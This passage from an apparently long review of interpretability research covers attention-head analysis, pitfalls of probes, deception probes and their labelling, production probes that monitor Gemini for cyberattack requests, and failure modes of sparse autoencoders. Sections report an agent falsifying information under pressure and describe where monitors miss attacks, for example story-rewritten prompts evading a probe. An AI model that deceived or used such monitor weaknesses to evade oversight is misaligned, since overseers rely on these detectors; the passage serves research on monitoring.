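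Luger and colleagues say they know of no confirmed case in a real language model of a feature hidden across heads. They want an example in which each head is hard to interpret by itself and the behaviour becomes visible only when the heads are viewed together. The shared previous-token behaviour probably doesn't qualify, since it is easy to see in a single head.

### Tracing the choice through features

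In July 2025 Anthropic published its own fix for attribution graphs in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). The method lists the feature pairs that contribute most to an attention head's score. It also computes how much of each edge in the graph each head carries, so readers know which heads to examine.

For the second step, Kamath and colleagues replaced transcoders with SAEs trained on the residual stream at every layer, and connected only neighbouring layers. Transcoder latents can be many layers apart, and the number of routes between them grows exponentially with the number of layers. With 32 heads per layer, there are 33³ = 35,937 possible routes through three layers, since at each layer a route either goes through one of the heads or stays in the residual stream. The drawback of using SAEs this way is that influence through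 the MLPs is no longer linear, so an explanation may hold for one prompt but not for similar ones.

The simplest test uses the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The old graph had an edge from "Sally" to "Sally". The new method finds that the important heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. An earlier set of heads had marked "Sally" as such a name. When the researchers removed that mark from the important heads' keys but left the values unchanged, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names.

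This is good causal evidence because the intervention changed only where the heads attended, but the researchers had to change roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough, which suggests that backup heads had been compensating.

The model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for the two questions had fairly similar inputs from the word "banana", so it wasn't clear why the answers differed. Different attention heads carried those inputs. One set attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and another set when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries alone flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model apparently checks the stated colour without first working out the right one, and a graph that adds all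 heads together doesn't show this.

For the multiple-choice question, the method confirmed that heads attend to a "correct answer" feature, and moving the feature between options changed the model's answer. The method couldn't trace how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from other tokens. It also doesn't automatically find the terms that keep a head from attending elsewhere, so a person has to look for them.

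Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid dictionaries. They collect cases in which a query and a key match on a chosen property and cases in which the two don't match, while holding other properties fixed. They average the matrix qkᵀ over each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys respond to the match.

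They applied this to heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out list items of a requested category. Each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, needed only one direction. Swapping the keys' components along these five directions between a fruit and an animal moved attention from one to the other, but not all of it.

In another task the model had to recall which box held the jam. Some heads found the box both by its place in the list, which took 2 or 3 dimensions, and by the word "jam", which took 9 or 10. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention. The method usefully shows how much of each score it leaves unexplained but, like a probe, it needs somebody to name the property first.

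### Replacing attention with something sparser

In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Lorsa, a counterpart to sparse dictionaries that substitutes for whole attention layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it replaces the 32 heads of a layer with about 32,000 small ones, each of which writes along a single direction. On any token, 128 of these small heads are active.

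On "36+62=", three of Lorsa's small heads fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and one to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. About a quarter of the small heads corresponded to behaviour spread over several of the model's original heads. This is evidence that the original heads share the work, if Lorsa's small heads are units the model itself uses.

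Nearly all of Lorsa's simplification is on the value side. When He and colleagues tried to shrink the queries and keys too, performance dropped significantly, so they kept the original 128 dimensions and let groups of small heads share them. Lorsa therefore gives readable units for what attention moves, but the reason attention looks where it does stays about as complicated as before. Lorsa also wastes capacity on dead parameters. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that these make up a substantial fraction of the total, and that starting training from the original heads' weights sharply reduces that fraction.

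Another option is to change the model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (December 2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues trained existing models further so that they would use as few connections between tokens as possible. Each possible connection gets a gate that is either open or closed. Training minimises the expected number of open gates while limiting how much worse the model can get at predicting text.

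The sparse version of GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections, and the sparse version of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo used 0.44%. The researchers allowed GPT-2's loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 and OLMo's from 2.25 to 2.29. To explain 90% of GPT-2's behaviour on a letter-copying task, they needed 9 attention heads in the sparse model and 61 in the original.

They then drew attribution graphs for ten prompts on both versions of GPT-2 and counted the heads and query-key pairs that carry each edge. To account for 90% of the attribution, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads. (A query-key pair is one head reading from one token to another, not a pair of features.) Computing a graph took minutes instead of hours.

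These figures make it much easier to find which heads to explain, but they don't explain them. Draye and colleagues still had to trace which features influenced the queries and keys, and they did this in detail for only one prompt, about the opposite of "large". The sparse GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original but may compute its predictions differently, so an explanation of it may not apply to the original. That matters to anyone auditing an existing model, though not to a developer willing to release the sparse version. The GPT-2 results also come from sequences of only 64 tokens, and in long texts attention has far more tokens to choose from.

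### Are attention patterns already readable?

In *Legible-by-Construction*, Oskin (July 2026) disagrees that the choice of where to read is the hard part. Oskin calls the attention pattern already legible, because anyone can plot it, and considers the value the opaque half. When an ordinary 125-million-parameter model continued "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst", Oskin translated the heads' outputs into vocabulary and got incoherent tokens, with "worst" below rank 44,000.

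Oskin's remedy is to train new models in which each entry of a value lies between 0 and 1, with some pressure to be selective. Between 44% and 62% of the entries became detectors for particular contexts, and the models performed about as well as a conventional one. The models were small, and each design had one training run. The experiments support the claim that values can be made more readable, but they don't test whether attention patterns are already readable.

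Luger and colleagues examined attention patterns in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found them typically hard to interpret. In two of the heads they studied, the value side was simpler than the query and key side. One head, which follows rhyme, attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break, as a head that repeats literal text would. Only its queries and keys match the sounds. The other head, which selects multiple-choice answers, also copies what it finds, but it looks for such varied things, including sentiment labels and speakers in a dialogue, that the researchers couldn't write a description precise enough to test. Two heads are too few to establish which side is harder to explain in general, but they show that a plotted pattern can leave the difficult part unexplained.

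The disagreement resembles an older one about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Attention looked promising because it gives an explicit map from token to token and because researchers found heads that seemed to follow grammar. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) compares this map to human reading patterns. Other researchers objected, most bluntly Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019).

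The formula for a head supports the objection. The output depends on weights multiplied by values, so a weight of 0.9 on a token whose value is close to zero has almost no effect on the output. If two tokens have the same value, changing how attention is divided between them doesn't change the output. An attention pattern records exactly how much each position counted in the average, but it doesn't by itself determine the effect on the prediction.

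An attention pattern may not identify the relevant word, because by the middle layers a position holds information from elsewhere in the text. Luger and colleagues studied a head that tends to link a country with places that don't belong to it. In 185 sentences that listed five cities in one country, one of them wrongly, the head attended from the country most strongly to the foreign city 98% of the time. In a real text about a trip to Zambia, the same head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a", with a weight of 0.87. An earlier head had copied information about Zambia to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, whereas with other African countries its median was 0.27. Someone reading the attention pattern would see a strong link between "Ivory" and "a" but couldn't tell that it was about Zambia.

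## When does a probe's high score mislead?

Companies already run probes on live systems. Google uses them in Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe's score measures how well its outputs match a set of labels, but people usually want to conclude more from it, such as that the network represents deception or uses grammar. That conclusion can be wrong if the probe learned to compute the property itself, if it detects something correlated with the property, or if the network never uses the information. A low score can also mislead if the network stores the information in a form the probe can't read.

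### When the probe does the work

A network's activations at a position usually reveal which word is there, so a flexible probe can memorise an answer for each word even if the network has computed nothing about grammar. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Their probes predicted which of 45 parts of speech a word had in its sentence. For comparison, they made a control task that assigned each word a random part of speech, which stayed the same in every sentence. These labels have no grammatical meaning, so a probe can learn them only by memorising. A probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the control task.

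| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe predicts meaningless labels almost as well as grammatical ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. The problem is mainly the probe, and making it smaller helped. Dropout, the usual way to regularize probes at the time, did not reliably help.

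Control tasks don't perfectly isolate the probe's own ability to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy drops substantially when the probes read a randomly initialised model instead of a trained one, so control accuracy also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from the activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. Labels take more bits to transmit if the probe has to memorise them word by word.

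Another check is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* did this for BERT, a 2018 language model, using 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing at every layer of the trained model, but they weren't statistically distinguishable from probes on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech were distinguishable only at the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it was already in the input words, so a probe's success there doesn't show that the network computed anything.

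### Information the network doesn't use

A network can also contain information that doesn't help with its task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

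Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. Without them, both scores fell to about 63%. But in a separate test with artificial strings, networks trained from scratch also encoded a randomly inserted letter that was irrelevant to the task. In these cases, the probe and the labels are fine and the network does hold the information, but it is a mistake to infer that the network uses it.

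To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. If a probe reads along a direction w of length 1, this step removes everything the probe can see:

h′ = h − (w · h) w

Removing one probe's directions may leave others that still predict the property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore trained a new probe after each removal and removed its directions too, until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still predict words.

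| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation, 41 classes | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing part-of-speech information damaged the model's word predictions much more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the model uses this information. A probe can also easily decode where a phrase starts, but the model predicted words just as well without that information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had no significant correlation with the damage from removal.

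The row for grammatical relations shows a weakness of the method. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 leaves only 30. Elazar and colleagues also gave the model back the correct labels and retrained its output layer. This fully restored word prediction for parts of speech but only brought it to 73.8% for grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information as well. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeats the experiments with two removal procedures intended to be more precise.

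If removing information from one layer doesn't change a model's predictions, the model may still use that information elsewhere. BERT, for example, may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last. Removal also had a small effect when the word to predict was hidden, as in BERT's training. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2% after removing information about where phrases end, and to 57.3% after removing random directions. As with attention heads, a backup elsewhere in the network could also hide the effect of a removal. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts removal with patching, which inserts information from another input and tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. The failed animal swap in Llama-3 8B was a patching test.

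### Reading something that goes along with the target

Suppose a probe is trained to detect harmful requests, and half of its 1,000 training prompts are harmful. Most of the harmful prompts begin with "How to" and most of the harmless ones don't, so the opening words alone predict the label correctly in 950 cases. The activations also contain a noisy signal of harmfulness itself, which predicts the label correctly 90% of the time.

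| How often phrasing matches harmfulness | Accuracy of a probe that reads only phrasing | Accuracy of a probe that reads only harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, as in training | 95% | 90% |
| 50%, the two are independent | 50% | 90% |
| 5%, the match is reversed | 5% | 90% |

Training will favour the phrasing. If the two signals disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that the phrasing is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or about two to one. So even a probe that can combine both signals does best on this training set by always following the phrasing and ignoring the better signal.

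Checking the probe on the 50 training cases in which phrasing and label disagree would expose the problem, because a probe that reads only phrasing gets all of them wrong. Testing it on held-out prompts from the same source would not, because it also scores 95% there. The problem comes from the choice of labelled examples, so neither a simpler probe nor a better network would fix it.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested probes for malicious requests. The probes were more than 98% accurate on prompts from the collections they were trained on, but often failed almost completely on new collections. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B scored 99.4% on data like its training data but recognised only 0.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench, a standard test set.

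Several experiments suggest that the probes relied on wording. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases also usually scored above 95% on the original data. When Wang and colleagues replaced the harmful content but kept the grammar, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", the probes still flagged 63 to 92% of the now harmless prompts. Rephrasing the harmless prompts mostly fixed this. The probes also wrongly flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

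Wang and colleagues took all the harmful training prompts from one collection and all the harmless ones from another, so a probe could use any difference in style between the collections as a shortcut. Their results are strong evidence against training probes this way. The results don't establish whether the models represent harmfulness, because a probe that has learned an easier signal gives no information about whether a harder one is present.

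### Probes for deception

Researchers usually score deception probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that these probes reached 0.96 to 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception.

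Later results have varied much more between test sets. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored a perfect 1.000 on data like their training data. The best score was 0.992 on one new test set but 0.706 on another, called Roleplaying. In the training data and the easier test, honest and deceptive examples had identical answers and differed only in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. In Roleplaying, the deception was in the answer itself. Model size may also partly explain the low score, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe scored 0.964 on Roleplaying with the larger Llama-3.3-70B.

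A probe can score well on a new topic by relying on a shortcut that works across topics. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about one of geography, science or history and tested it on the other two, and every combination scored 1.000. But each topic had only 12 facts, and all the lies followed the same template. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise this template.

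*The Truth Was Never Gone* gives an example of a reversed correlation. When a model answers honestly, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give. Truth probes trained only in such contexts scored near zero on deceptive cases, while probes trained on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000, so the activations evidently did contain the truth. A score near zero is much worse than guessing, because it means the probe ranked almost every pair the wrong way round, as one would expect if it tracked the answer the model was about to give instead of the truth.

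von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for such shortcuts. They built three datasets in which truth runs against something that usually accompanies it:

- In one, earlier examples in the prompt make the false answer more likely than the true one.
- In another, the model plays a character who privately believes the falsehood.
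- In the third, the false answer obeys an instruction and the true one breaks it. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets, where the correct 13 appears in round brackets and an incorrect 11 in square ones.

All eight probes failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe passed all three and did best overall. It was also linear, but its training data included elementary facts with answers that conflicted with instructions. This supports the view that the data were the main problem. However, nobody can list every possible shortcut in advance, so the new probe may still rely on one that the three tests don't cover.

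Even a probe with a high AUROC may be of little use at the false-alarm rates people can tolerate. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents working under pressure, and its probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of the runs with falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%. False alarms also add up over a run. At 2% per turn, an honest agent would set off at least one alarm in about a third of its 20-turn runs if errors on different turns were independent.

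The agent that did the falsifying in *AgentDecept* was a Gemini model, but the researchers replayed its record through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detected what a second model represents about a visible record, which can be useful for auditing but gives no direct access to the Gemini model's intentions.

### What counts as a lie?

The deception results also depend on labels that may be wrong. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. They worry most about strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like a stick insect, which creates false beliefs without any such strategy.

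Role-play is a common reason to doubt a benchmark's dishonesty labels. In one benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which the benchmark would label as dishonest, but it also described its own posture and rush of adrenaline, as if writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to write the benchmark's prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

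A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it maintained this so persistently that they think its statements about being Qwen may have been sincere. If so, a dataset that labelled those statements as lies would train a probe on mislabelled honest statements.

One workaround is to label a response as deceptive when the model's written reasoning states the intention to deceive. This gives reliable positive examples, but it labels all deception that the reasoning doesn't mention as honest, so a probe that only detects talk about deceiving would get a perfect score. Another is to look for statements the model believes to be false, whatever its intention, but this still requires knowing what the model believes.

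von Klinski and colleagues avoid part of the problem by definition. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says in its normal assistant role, even when it is playing a flat-earther. This makes sense for protecting users from falsehoods, but a probe that follows the character's beliefs fails their test, and someone interested in intent might consider that probe correct.

Even with better labels, a deception probe can work only if different acts of deception have something in common inside the network. Smith and colleagues expect simple, reflexive kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms by default. If so, a probe trained on those kinds could miss strategic deception.

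### When the probe misses what is there

A linear probe can fail to detect information that a network has when the network stores it in a format that doesn't match the probe's, as with the small recurrent networks that store position as magnitude. A probe of another form may succeed. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, encountered a practical version of this problem when building probes to detect requests for cyberattacks.

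A simple probe gives each token a linear score and averages the scores over the prompt. If 100 tokens of an attack score 10 each and all other tokens score −1, the average in a prompt of 1,000 tokens is 0.1, just above a threshold of zero. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens the average is about −1, and the probe misses the attack. Taking the highest score instead avoids this but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has about a 59% chance of a false alarm.

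Kramár and colleagues' results show both effects. Except where noted, they trained the probes only on short prompts.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, learned weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Probe using highest scores, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
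| Attention probe, best ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

A probe that looks at ten tokens at a time finds the information without training on long prompts, so the information was already in the activations. Training on long prompts also works, but it took 22 times as much compute.

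### Why probes remain hard to beat as monitors

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't explain how the network works. If the activations reliably distinguish attacks from other requests, a monitor can use them whether or not the network uses that information to write its answer. The correlation only has to hold on the inputs the monitor receives.

Probes also cost very little to run, because the model computes the activations anyway. Kramár and colleagues estimate that a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model monitor. Their chosen probe had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite. The weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

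Probes and language models work well together as monitors. The chosen probe gives false alarms on about 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. Among a million prompts containing 100 attacks, it would catch about 91 of the attacks and raise about 7,000 false alarms. A language model can check the prompts the probe is uncertain about. When Kramár and colleagues sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination had a lower error than either monitor alone, although the error bars were wide.

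Training on harmless security questions that resemble attacks probably helped avoid the shortcuts that Wang and colleagues found. The chosen probe still gave false alarms on 6.7% of such questions in the test. It also missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to get past it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21% of them.

Any more elaborate monitoring method, including one based on sparse dictionaries, should have to beat a probe trained on the same labels. If a simple probe scores well on new kinds of input, and controls rule out the obvious shortcuts, then the activations carry accessible information about the labelled property, or about something that tracks it across all the inputs tested. Experts can write and label such inputs for cyberattacks. Smith and colleagues point out that a probe for strategic deception might already generalise well, but nobody could show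 that it does without trustworthy examples.

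## Why do sparse dictionaries split, merge and omit features?

Unlike probes, sparse dictionaries learn without labels, so the training objective alone determines what becomes a latent. The objective favors accurate reconstruction with few active latents but doesn't require a latent to match a feature, so a dictionary can score better with latents that don't match the features than with latents that do.

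### Absorption

Whenever the feature "short" is present, so is the more general feature "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) showed that with such hierarchies, an SAE's latent for the general feature fails to activate on some of its examples, because a latent for a more specific feature has absorbed its contribution.

In their construction, w₁ is the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ is the direction for "short". The two are perpendicular and have length 1, and each feature has the value 1 when it is present. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption:

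z₁ = ReLU((w₁ − δw₂) · h)

z₂ = ReLU(w₂ · h)

ĥ = z₁w₁ + z₂(w₂ + δw₁)

| Token | Probability | h | z₁ | z₂ | ĥ | z₁ + z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't start with S | p₀₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another word with S | p₁₀ | w₁ | 1 | 0 | w₁ | 1 |
| "short" | p₁₁ | w₁ + w₂ | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)w₁ + w₂ + δw₁ = w₁ + w₂ | 2 − δ |

The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If the sparsity penalty is the sum of the latents, its average is

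p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

At δ = 0, each latent matches one feature. At δ = 1, the "starts with S" latent is inactive on "short", and the "short" latent supplies both directions. When both probabilities are 0.1, this change lowers the penalty from 0.3 to 0.2.

The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best solution overall. It also assumes perpendicular directions, constant strengths and no biases, and it lets a decoder direction grow longer without increasing the penalty. Many SAEs fix decoder directions at length 1. In that case z₂ would have to rise to √2 at δ = 1, but the penalty would still fall from 0.3 to about 0.24.

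Training leads to this solution in small experiments. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with four latents on four synthetic features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature could occur only together with a more general feature, absorption appeared. The absorption was partial if the general feature's strength varied. With both features at full strength, the general latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1, and it switched off when the general feature's strength dropped to 0.75.

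The same thing happens in Gemma 2 2B. Chanin and colleagues checked how well latents from Gemma Scope indicate a word's first letter. In one dictionary for layer 3, latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it is inactive on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

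Shi and colleagues found that deleting latent 1085 on "short" reduced S's lead over the average of the other letters by more than 6 logits, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5 logits. After Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction, deleting the latent no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the model relied on the absorbed component.

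Across the Gemma Scope dictionaries, the average absorption rate reaches about 35% of the words that a probe classifies correctly, and it is higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate depends on thresholds that the researchers set by hand. It probably misses many cases, because it counts absorption only when the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent dominates, but nobody has estimated its false positive rate. Spelling is an unusually clean hierarchy, so the rate may not apply to other features.

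The texts on which latent 6510 is most active contain words that start with S, so someone who reads them has no reason to suspect an exception. Similarly, a latent that seems to detect deception might stay inactive on one common type of deception if that type had its own latent.

### Splitting one feature into many

Splitting occurs when a wider dictionary uses several latents for something that a narrower dictionary covers with one. Absorption is a harmful form of splitting, but splitting can also be harmless. For example, one Gemma Scope dictionary has separate latents for words that start with a lowercase "l" and words that start with a capital "L", and a reader can easily recognise both.

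But splits don't always follow a distinction in the data. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) gives an example with two features. A coin flip picks one of two opposite points in 100 dimensions, each at distance 2 from the origin. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 then shifts the point in every dimension. The ideal dictionary has two latents, one for each of the two original points.

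A dictionary with 1,000 latents in random directions, drawn from the same distribution as the data, had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the two-latent dictionary. This was true for every penalty weight up to about 7, where the two-latent dictionary was almost never active. The comparison estimates these totals for unlimited data, so a larger training set would not reverse the result.

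Nearly all the variance in this example is noise. The two latents can explain at most about 5% of it, and the 1,000 latents lower the loss by reconstructing some of the noise. This makes the example extreme, but the same behaviour lowers the loss whenever activations contain something other than sparse features. In sentences like the one about Mary and John, the order of the two names is a yes-or-no property. Shi and colleagues report that a dictionary for GPT-2 small spread this property over at least ten latents, which were active on small sets of prompts. These sets were mostly separate and had no obvious meaning.

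*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that a dictionary must split a feature to reconstruct it accurately if the feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that can be active together. This adds to the difficulties with curved features.

Splitting also depends on the dictionary size the researcher chooses. Shi and colleagues report that transcoders for a small language model used more latents as the dictionary grew. When Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model's weights, they varied the number of available pieces eightfold, but the number in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000. A stable count is better evidence about the network than one that changes with the researcher's settings, though it doesn't prove that the pieces are correct.

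### Merging features that occur together

Narrow dictionaries can instead merge features that occur together. Suppose a dictionary has one latent, but the data contain two features with perpendicular directions. Feature A is present in 20% of inputs, and feature B is present in half of those and nowhere else. If the latent points along A and has an activation of 1 whenever A is present, the average squared error is 0.1, all from missing B. Adding half of B's direction to the latent cuts the error to 0.05, but the latent then adds half of B every time A is present, even when B is absent.

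Shi and colleagues call this behaviour hedging. Hedging gets stronger as dictionaries get narrower, whereas absorption gets stronger as they get wider, so changing the width tends to replace one error with the other.

However, a merged latent may be correct, since a network might itself store correlated features along similar directions, as Prieto and colleagues' toy networks did. A dictionary that reproduces this arrangement describes the network correctly, even though it doesn't match a list of the features in the data.

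The number of latents that can be active at once also affects which features a dictionary learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found that dictionaries mix correlated features when this number is too low and learn other poor mixtures when it is too high. The paper concluded that the number is too low in many commonly used dictionaries.

On the first-letter task in Gemma, latents tended to be precise but miss many examples when the dictionary had few active latents. When it had many, they caught more examples but had more false positives. There may be no single best setting. On synthetic data, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that the number of active latents that gave the most accurate directions differed from the number that made latents activate most accurately on the right inputs.

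### Different seeds, different latents

If a dictionary recovers the network's own features, training it again from different random weights should produce the same latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the initial weights. It counted a latent as reappearing in another SAE if some latent there had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In the main setting, about 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

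The figures depend on the type of SAE. The table shows four designs with similar numbers of active latents.

| Design | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU, a learned threshold for each latent | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| HierarchicalTopK, trained for several sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
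| TopK, keeps the 64 largest latents | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The design with the most stable latents explains the least variance. A stable latent also isn't necessarily correct. Absorption lowers the loss, so we should expect this error to recur across training runs.

Agreement between seeds can be much lower in larger models. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same text with different seeds. The share of latents with a match in the other SAE was 54% for GPT-2, 39% for Gemma 2B and 11% for Llama 3.1 8B. They trained these SAEs on only 100 to 150 million tokens, which may partly explain the low figures. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable share of latents falls early in training but levels off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

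The unstable latents in GPT-2 were less important to the model than the stable ones. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable latents, and often responded to superficial patterns such as fragments of words. Removing them harmed the model's predictions much less than removing stable latents, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many.

Individual unstable latents differed between runs, but as a group they occupied much the same part of the activation space. The main directions of one run's unstable latents also accounted well for those of other runs. Similarly, two maps of a field can cover the same ground with axes at different angles.

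To test this explanation, Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. SAEs almost always recovered the other 80, but latents for the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

This result makes the unstable latents look less like noise, but it doesn't make them much easier to interpret. By Gerasimov and colleagues' measure, the unstable latents in GPT-2 still span several hundred dimensions, 59 to 65% as many as the activations have, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that some unstable latents may have other causes.

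Dictionaries of different widths also contain different features. In a study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues added latents from a large GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one, choosing latents that had no close match there. The smaller dictionary's reconstruction error fell by about 10%, so it had been missing information.

Leask and colleagues also trained one dictionary on the 49,152 decoder directions of another. It explained about 55% of their variance with about four active latents per direction. In earlier work with this technique, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". The latents of an ordinary dictionary therefore aren't basic units. Their parts may not be the network's units either, because reconstructing decoder directions doesn't show that the network uses those parts.

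### Tests with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers also test SAEs on data made from known directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports the result mentioned earlier, in which SAEs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of 3,200 directions. The SAEs had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active latents, 20. A direction counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

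Recovery varied widely with the design of the SAE and with how often the features occurred.

| Design | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are common and others rare |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, exactly 20 active latents on each input | 99.9% | 43% |
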